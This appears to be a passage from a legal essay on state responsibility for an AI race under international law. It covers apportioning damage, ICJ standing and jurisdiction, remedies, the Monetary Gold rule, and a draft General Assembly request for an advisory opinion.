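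The greatest difficulty is estimating the risks. With two states, the court needs four estimates, and each additional state doubles the number, so five states would require 32. Most of these would describe situations that never happened, such as a world in which only the third and fifth states raced. Experts could give a range of plausible figures, but a judge should not treat the calculated result as more precise than the estimates behind it.

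#### Why emissions are easier to divide

A tonne of carbon dioxide adds roughly the same amount of warming regardless of who emits it or how much other states emit. A court can therefore estimate one state's contribution to warming without first deciding how other states behaved.

Some double counting remains, because damage can rise faster than temperature. Climate economists often assume that damage rises with the square of warming. Suppose state A causes 6 units of warming and state B causes 4, so that the total damage is 10², or 100. Without A, the damage would be 4², or 16, so removing A avoids 84 units of damage. Without B, it would be 6², or 36, so removing B avoids 64. The two add up to 148, which is again more than the total.

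But the average over both orders gives A (36 + 84)/2 = 60 and B (16 + 64)/2 = 40, which equal their shares of the warming. Under this assumption, emission shares are still a fair way to divide the damage, even though the damage is not proportional to emissions. They would work less well if a small amount of extra warming triggered a sudden change, such as the collapse of an ice sheet.

An AI race has no unit like the tonne of emissions for measuring each state's share. In the example, A's carelessness adds 4 points of risk if B is careful and 16 points if B is not. Even with perfect records of what happened in A's data centres, no one could work out A's share from those records alone, because it depends partly on what B did.

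### What a court could measure instead

A court could consider five measures: computing power, capability, spending, regulatory fault and the capacity to prevent harm. None of them measures responsibility directly.

#### Computing power and spending

Computing power is an attractive basis for dividing responsibility because analysts can count chips and data centres. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in its dataset in March 2025, and China about 15 percent. The International Energy Agency estimated that the United States used 45 percent of the world's data centre electricity in 2024, and China 25 percent. Stanford University's AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China.

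The table shows each country's share if a court divided a $100 billion loss between these two alone. It assumes that both were in breach, but only so that the measures can be compared.

| Measure | United States would owe | China would owe |
|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputer performance, March 2025 | $83 billion | $17 billion |
| Data centre electricity, 2024 | $64 billion | $36 billion |
| Private AI investment, 2024 | $92 billion | $8 billion |

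China's share is more than four times as large under one measure as under another, although neither country's conduct has changed. The figures are also old for this industry. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had been doubling every nine months, so a court would need figures from the time of the breach.

Each figure has weaknesses. The supercomputer dataset covered only about 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and companies or governments may keep some systems secret. Electricity figures include data centres that store photographs or run shops' websites. Private investment figures leave out government money, which is important in China, and include companies' spending on safety.

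Counting computers by location creates another problem. In the earlier example of a French model trained in Norway, the computers would count towards Norway's total, although France had more power over the safety tests. Counting by ownership would assign them to the data centre owner's home country, which might be neither France nor Norway.

#### Capability

Capability is a more direct measure of danger than computing power, because a model that can hack into power stations is a greater threat than a large computer that forecasts the weather. A court could compare the results of safety evaluations and assign a larger share of responsibility to the countries whose firms built the most dangerous models.

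But test scores do not measure risk on a common scale, so a model that passes twice as many hacking tests is not necessarily twice as dangerous. The leading firms also have stronger models that they have not released, so public results may understate their capability. And in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, a weaker team may take less care because it is behind. A measure based only on capability could therefore assign the careful leader responsibility for the danger that a reckless competitor created.

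#### Regulatory fault

Dividing responsibility by regulatory fault fits the law best, because the wrong in an AI race would be a government's failure to take enough care. Judges could compare what each government knew, which precautions it didn't take and how long the failure lasted. The space treaty also divides responsibility by fault.

Fault is hard to express as a percentage, however, and it differs from causal influence. One government might ignore every warning about a developer whose models could do little harm, while another makes a smaller mistake about the most powerful model in the world. Judges would have to consider the effect of each failure as well as how serious it was.

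#### Capacity to prevent harm

In the Bosnia case, the ICJ held that Serbia's duty to prevent genocide depended on its influence over the people who committed it. A court could similarly assign a larger share of responsibility to a government that had the power to stop a dangerous AI release.

The court risks counting capacity twice. A richer and more capable state must already meet a higher standard of care, so capacity helps determine whether it breached its duty. If the court used capacity again to set the state's share of responsibility, a capable state that narrowly missed a high standard might pay more than a less capable one that made no effort.

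#### Choosing among them

A claimant with an indivisible injury should ask for full reparation from each state in breach and propose a division by fault as an alternative. To support the division, it should show how each government's failure increased the danger. Computing power and model capability can be part of that evidence, because a missing safety rule matters more where firms are training the most powerful models. If the judges cannot distinguish between the wrongdoers, equal shares are easier to defend than a precise percentage based on a poor measure.

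The claimant can test whether a proposed measure is still connected to the wrong by asking whether the defendant's percentage would be the same if the defendant had obeyed the law. State A would have 60 percent of the computing power whether or not it required safety tests, so that percentage alone doesn't measure how much of the damage came from its failure to require them.

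## Bringing a claim or asking a court for an opinion

A government with a strong case against a careless AI power still needs standing, which is the right to bring the claim, and a court with jurisdiction to hear it. The ICJ's climate opinion makes standing easier to establish, but jurisdiction still depends on consent, and neither the United States nor China has given general consent to the ICJ's jurisdiction.

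### Who may bring a claim

Normally only an injured state may complain of a breach. But states owe some obligations *erga omnes*, to the international community as a whole, and any state may object when another breaks one. The Court held that states' duties to protect the climate are of this kind, reasoning that all states have a common interest in protecting "global environmental commons like the atmosphere and the high seas" (paragraphs 439 to 443 of the text the UN General Assembly circulated).

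A state that has suffered no injury can demand that the wrongdoer end the breach and give assurances that it will not happen again. It cannot claim compensation for itself, but it can ask the wrongdoer to compensate the victims. Kenya could therefore ask a court to order reparation for Morocco. Papadaki points out that such a claimant does not have to prove injury, so it also does not have to prove that the breach caused it any loss.

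It is doubtful that safety from catastrophic AI qualifies, because it is not a physical thing that all states share, as the atmosphere is. A claimant could stay within the Court's reasoning by complaining only of risks to the shared environment, such as a cyberattack that poisons the high seas, but that would leave out most of what people fear from an AI race.

A broader argument relies on human rights. In the 1970 *Barcelona Traction* case, the ICJ included respect for basic human rights, such as protection from slavery and racial discrimination, among the obligations that states owe to everyone. A court might agree that every state has an interest in the right to life, yet doubt that this interest extends to how another government tests software.

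The most ambitious argument is that humanity's survival is a common good. The Court said that rules on "global common goods, such as the climate system" may produce obligations *erga omnes*, and "such as" implies that there are others. It also relied on treaties that call climate change a common concern of humankind. For AI, a claimant could cite the Council of Europe's framework convention, which, Druzin and colleagues note, acknowledges "problems confronting humankind" as a result of advances in AI. This is weak support compared with the climate treaties, which nearly every state has joined. The argument works best for loss of control, because a system that nobody can control might endanger every country, including the one that built it. It works poorly for an attack on one country's hospitals, since that country can bring its own claim.

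All these arguments concern who may enforce a duty. The claimant must still show that the duty exists.

### Which remedies would help

In paragraphs 445 to 455, the Court set out the possible consequences of a breach. The table ranks them by their likely value in an AI race. The Court was discussing emissions, so the ranking and examples are inferences.

| Remedy | What it could mean for AI | Main weakness |
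|---|---|---|
| Performing the duty and ending the breach | Requiring safety tests that the government had neglected | The government may ignore the order |
| Assurances and guarantees of non-repetition | A law that keeps the tests in place after the next election | The Court orders them only where circumstances require |
| Satisfaction | A formal declaration that the government broke the law, or an apology | It does not make any model safer |
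| Restitution | Rebuilding a power station or restoring a river | It may be impossible |
| Compensation | Payment for the remaining damage | It comes after the disaster and requires proof of causation |

Compensation ranks last because it comes after the harm. It could be worth a great deal after a moderate accident, such as a flooded mine. If a catastrophe destroyed several economies, there might be nobody able to pay it, and after human extinction there would be nobody left to receive it. The prospect of a large award could still make governments more careful beforehand, but only if they expected a court to hear the case.

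A claimant need not show damage to demand that a state end a breach and promise not to repeat it. A defendant would cite the Bosnia case, in which the ICJ said that a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only if the event occurs. The claimant's best answer is that the climate opinion treats a failure to regulate, or to assess a risk, as wrongful in itself. The claimant could also cite the UN Human Rights Committee, which, according to Druzin and colleagues, says that a state may violate the right to life by failing to address a threat even if nobody dies. But in the climate opinion the ICJ had evidence that emissions were already causing harm, so it is unclear whether its reasoning would extend to a claim about a purely future AI disaster.

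#### What an order could require

Paragraph 447 allows for an order that a state revoke the laws and administrative measures that make up its breach. The ICJ usually leaves the choice of means to the defendant. An order against the United States, for example, might require it to:

1. ensure that an independent body assesses any model capable of attacking essential infrastructure before its developer releases it or uses it widely inside the company;
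2. give that body the power to delay or stop the release;
3. revoke any federal measure that prevents American authorities from doing this;
4. warn other governments promptly about serious incidents;
5. report to the Court on its progress every six months.

The order would bind only the United States, so each item should be worth having even if China did nothing. A demand that American firms stop altogether would invite the backfire defence.

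Enforcement is a serious weakness. Under article 94 of the UN Charter, a state that wins a case can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, but the United States and China can each veto the Council's decision. The United States used its veto this way in 1986, after losing a case brought by Nicaragua.

A full case also takes years. The Court can order provisional measures sooner if there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm to rights that the claimant plausibly has. In South Africa's genocide case against Israel, it issued its first order four weeks after South Africa filed. Such orders are binding. An order requiring a developer to preserve a model and its test records would be relatively easy to justify. But before ordering any measures, the Court must find that it probably has jurisdiction.

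### Whether the Court can hear the case

The ICJ can decide a dispute between states only if they have consented. A state can consent in advance by making a declaration under the "optional clause" of the Court's Statute. The declaration applies only to disputes with other states that have also made one. Most of the states in the earlier examples have not made a declaration.

| Host state | Optional-clause declaration |
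|---|---|
| United States | None; it announced its withdrawal in 1985 |
| China | None; in 1972 the People's Republic refused to recognise the previous government's declaration |
| France | None; it withdrew in 1974, during a dispute over its nuclear tests |
| South Korea | None |
| United Kingdom | Yes, with several exceptions |
| Norway | Yes |

Britain's declaration excludes disputes with present or former members of the Commonwealth, so Vanuatu and Tuvalu could not use it. A claimant must also give Britain six months' notice, during which Britain could change its terms. Since 2017 Britain has excluded cases about nuclear weapons unless the other four recognised nuclear powers also consent and take part. A government worried about litigation could add a similar condition for cases about AI.

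Verfassungsblog (2024) also lists Germany, Canada and the Netherlands among the states with declarations. But a state can narrow its consent after being sued. Germany amended its declaration in October 2025 in response to Nicaragua's case over Gaza. Marquardt (2026), in *Necessitated Negotiations*, describes the change as a more restrictive approach to judicial settlement.

#### Treaty clauses

Many treaties let one party take another to court in a dispute about the treaty. For AI, the most useful is probably the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. China, France, Britain, South Korea and Norway are parties, and a dispute about marine pollution can go to compulsory arbitration. China has opted out of arbitration for disputes over sea boundaries and military activities, among others, but not for pollution in general. If Chinese carelessness let an AI system disable sewage works and pollute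 a shared sea, a coastal state could bring a claim without needing China's consent again.

The Philippines did something similar in 2013. In 2016 the arbitrators found, among other things, that China had breached its duty to protect the marine environment in the South China Sea. China took no part and rejected the award. The United States has never joined the convention, so other states cannot use this route against it.

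Other clauses are less promising. The United States and China both excluded the ICJ's jurisdiction when they joined the Genocide Convention. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, complaints go to the Security Council, where both have a veto. Parties to the Council of Europe's AI convention settle disputes by negotiation or other means they choose. Some old American friendship treaties let the other party go to the ICJ, but they protect trade, investment and nationals, so a claimant would have to present an AI disaster as a breach of those protections.

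A government can also consent after another state has sued it, as France did in 2006 when Djibouti brought a case. An American or Chinese government might do this if it expected to win, but a claimant cannot rely on that.

The Marshall Islands ran into all these difficulties in 2014, when it sued nine nuclear-armed states over the failure to negotiate disarmament. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went forward, because the other six states had not consented. In 2016 the Court dismissed those three cases, finding that the Marshall Islands had not shown that a dispute existed when it filed them. A state bringing a claim over AI should first send the defendant a detailed complaint and give it time to reply, so that the disagreement is on record.

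### When an absent state blocks the case

Even if one defendant consents, the Court may have to decline to decide a case whose real subject is the legal interests of a state that has not consented. This rule comes from the *Monetary Gold* case of 1954. During the Second World War, German forces had taken gold belonging to the Albanian national bank from Rome. Italy claimed the gold as compensation for Albania's seizure of an Italian interest in the bank, while Britain claimed it towards the unpaid damages from *Corfu Channel*. The ICJ could not decide Italy's claim without first ruling on whether Albania had wronged Italy. It declined to decide the claim because Albania was not a party and its legal interests would have been "the very subject-matter" of the decision.

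In *Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru (Nauru v. Australia)* (1992), Australia objected that judging it would also mean judging its fellow administrators, Britain and New Zealand. The International Court of Justice rejected the objection because it did not have to decide the other two states' responsibility first, although a ruling against Australia might have implications for them.

Portugal also sued Australia over its treaty with Indonesia about the seabed off East Timor, which Indonesia had occupied. In 1995 the Court declined to decide the case, because it would first have had to rule on whether Indonesia could lawfully make the treaty. The Court accepted that the East Timorese people's right to self-determination was owed *erga omnes*, but held that this did not remove the need for Indonesia's consent. A duty owed to everyone therefore gives a claimant standing, but the Court still needs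 jurisdiction.

According to the international lawyer Alexander Orakhelashvili, *East Timor* is the only later case in which the rule changed the outcome. The University of Birmingham's *The indispensable party doctrine resurfaces in Nicaragua v Germany* criticises that decision for distorting the original rule, because the Court in *Monetary Gold* had been asked to dispose of Albania's own property. A claimant would still run a risk by treating *East Timor* as a mistake the Court will not repeat.

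#### Applying the rule to an AI race

*Inter-State Climate Change Litigation and the Monetary Gold Principle* (Sendut, 2021) considers how the rule would apply to a climate case. The defendant would argue that many states had broken the same duty in the same way, so a ruling against one would condemn them all. Sendut replies that Nauru's case went ahead although the same duty bound all three administering states. Those states had acted together, and states that act independently are even less closely connected. The rule bars a case only if a ruling on the absent state is a logical precondition for judging the defendant.

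This reasoning helps a claim over an AI race because each government is responsible for its own failure to regulate. The next table applies it to claims against the United States in a case where China is absent, assuming the Court somehow has jurisdiction over the United States.

| Claim against the United States | Must the Court rule on China's responsibility? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| It failed to require safety tests | No | The case can go ahead |
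| Its carelessness made Chinese firms less careful | No, because what Chinese firms did is a question of fact | The case can probably go ahead |
| It helped the Chinese government to break international law | Yes | The Court must decline |
| It owes a percentage based on each government's fault | Probably, in order to compare them | The Court may refuse to calculate that percentage |

The last row affects how a claimant should ask for money. Asking the court to divide compensation by fault is attractive when every wrongdoer is in court, but with China absent, it would be safer to ask for full reparation or a global sum. In Congo's case against Uganda, the Court set the amount Uganda had to pay without ruling on what other states owed.

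The defendant's arguments can also make the absent state's conduct an issue in the case. If the United States said it had relaxed its rules as a countermeasure against a Chinese breach, the Court could not accept the defence without finding that China had broken the law. The Court might be able to reject the defence on other grounds, for instance because skipping safety tests endangers third countries.

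A claim that one power refused to co-operate is harder to separate from the other's conduct. In the Marshall Islands' case against Britain, Judge Peter Tomka, unlike the majority, thought a dispute existed. He still considered the case inadmissible because he thought the Court could not properly assess Britain's conduct in disarmament talks without hearing from the other nuclear powers. The majority did not decide that point. The claimant could reduce the problem by relying on conduct that is unreasonable whatever the rival does, such as never appointing anyone to answer an incident hotline.

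Nicaragua's case against Germany over German support for Israel, which is not a party, may soon clarify the rule. Hearings on Germany's preliminary objections ended on 10 September 2026 (McIntyre 2026, *Schrödinger’s Breach*). One of the objections is that Israel is absent, which Longobardo (2026) discusses in *Symposium on Jurisdiction, Responsibility, and Temporality*. The ruling will matter most for claims against states that supply chips or money to another country's AI programme. Völkerrechtsblog argues that the general interest every state has in an *erga omnes* duty cannot trigger the rule, because otherwise nobody could enforce such duties at the ICJ. But a state accused of contributing to the breach may have an individual interest that does trigger it.

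### Asking for an advisory opinion

An advisory opinion avoids both obstacles, because the Court does not need the consent of the states whose duties it describes. Sparks (2022) uses this contrast to argue that the consent principle behind *Monetary Gold* is "an empty formalism". Hofbauer (2023), in *Not Just a Participation Trophy*, asks whether advisory opinions may be better suited to protecting public interests than two-party lawsuits. They probably are for AI, at least at first, because no claimant can sue the two main host states over the race as a whole. However, an advisory opinion does not order anyone to do anything.

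The UN General Assembly and the Security Council may ask the ICJ about any legal question, while other authorised UN bodies may ask only about matters within their activities, as Verfassungsblog explains. In 1996 the ICJ refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about the legality of nuclear weapons because it was outside the organisation's work. The UN's telecommunications agency might meet the same objection if it asked about the risk of human extinction from AI. The Security Council is unlikely to ask because its permanent members can veto a request, so the General Assembly is the remaining option.

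No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly. Ordinary resolutions need a majority of the members voting for or against, and important questions need two-thirds. The Assembly's 1994 request for an opinion on nuclear weapons passed by 78 votes to 43, slightly less than two-thirds, and the Court answered it. The sponsors of an AI request should still aim for a much larger majority, because a narrow vote would make it easier for the losing side to dismiss the opinion.

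The United States and China neither sponsored nor opposed the climate request, according to International Intrigue's *UN brings climate change to the world court*, though the United States warned that going to court would "likely accentuate disagreements". Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the politics of 2023 as a "radically different multilateral landscape". The United States would probably oppose an AI request openly, and some poorer countries might fear that strict duties would slow their access to AI.

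#### Whether the answer would come in time

The Assembly requested the climate opinion in March 2023, two weeks after GPT-4 was released, and the Court delivered it almost 28 months later, in July 2025. By the week of the opinion, OpenAI and Google had announced that their AI systems had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If the Court took as long again, a request adopted in March 2027 would produce an opinion in July 2029. Vanuatu also spent eighteen months building its coalition before the Assembly made the climate request.

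The Court can move faster when the Assembly says that a question is urgent. It took seven months to give its 2004 opinion on the legality of Israel's wall in the West Bank, and ten months to give its 2025 opinion on Israel's duties towards UN agencies. An AI request should therefore ask the Court to treat it as urgent, and should raise fewer issues than the climate request did. An opinion on who must assess a danger, and when, would last longer than one about particular models or tests, which could go out of date even in ten months.

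#### A sample question

This draft follows the two-part structure of resolution 77/276:

> Having regard to the UN Charter, the right to life, the duty of due diligence, and the duties to prevent significant harm and to co-operate, the General Assembly urgently requests an opinion on the following questions:
>
> (a) What obligations do States have under international law to prevent significant harm to people, other States and the environment from advanced artificial intelligence that public or private actors develop under their jurisdiction or control, including where competition between actors in different States increases the risk?
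>
> (b) What are the legal consequences for a State that breaches these obligations, both before and after harm occurs?

The climate resolution asked only about harm to the climate system and the rest of the environment. A question about AI with the same limit would almost certainly get an answer, but it would leave out much of the danger. The broader wording asks the Court to decide whether a general duty exists, and the Court could find that it does not. That risk is serious because an unfavourable opinion would be hard to undo. In the 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which the Assembly had requested, the judges split seven to seven on the central issue and the president's casting vote settled it. The Court could not say whether using the weapons would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence.

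Part (b) departs from the climate text, which asked about states that "have caused significant harm", because copying those words could lead the Court to discuss only remedies that apply after a disaster. The mention of competition is also deliberate, because without it the Court could describe each state's duties separately and never address the race. Papadaki shows how much such choices matter. The judges treated five terms in part (b) of the climate request as key to its meaning, and "future generations" was not one of them, although the Assembly had included it.

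The draft names no country. Naming the United States and China would produce a more specific answer, but they could object that the Assembly was using an opinion to settle a dispute without their consent. Britain made a similar objection to the 2022 request about Israel's occupation, according to Opinio Juris' *Should the ICJ Answer the General Assembly’s Request for an Advisory Opinion* (2023). The Court answered that request anyway, but a general question gives opponents fewer grounds to object.

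The word "advanced" is deliberately vague because a threshold in computing power could be obsolete before the hearings. The draft also covers military AI because it does not exclude it. An express exclusion would win votes from the major powers, but they could then describe their most dangerous projects as military. The preamble would have to supply the facts. The United Nations University's *Request for an Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2024) records that the climate resolution called climate change "an unprecedented challenge of civilizational proportions". The resolution also cited earlier Assembly resolutions. An AI preamble could cite the Assembly's 2024 resolution on safe AI and, if the sponsors wait until 2027, the UN scientific panel's comprehensive report.

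#### Who might propose it

Academic work already contains much of the legal argument for a request. Druzin and colleagues argue that a duty to regulate exists, but leave the form of regulation for others to work out. An advisory opinion could test that argument and begin to define what the duty requires. *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (Opinio Juris, 2025) instead looks to the International Criminal Court for lessons on enforcement. That approach presupposes a ban that states have not agreed to, whereas a request for an opinion needs only a sponsor and enough votes.

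The natural sponsors would be states that have no leading AI firms and would suffer from a disaster they could not prevent. Vanuatu's climate campaign shows that such a state can succeed, but Vanuatu could rely on existing treaties, settled science and decades of negotiation. An AI campaign would have less of that support and would have to ask the Court for more.
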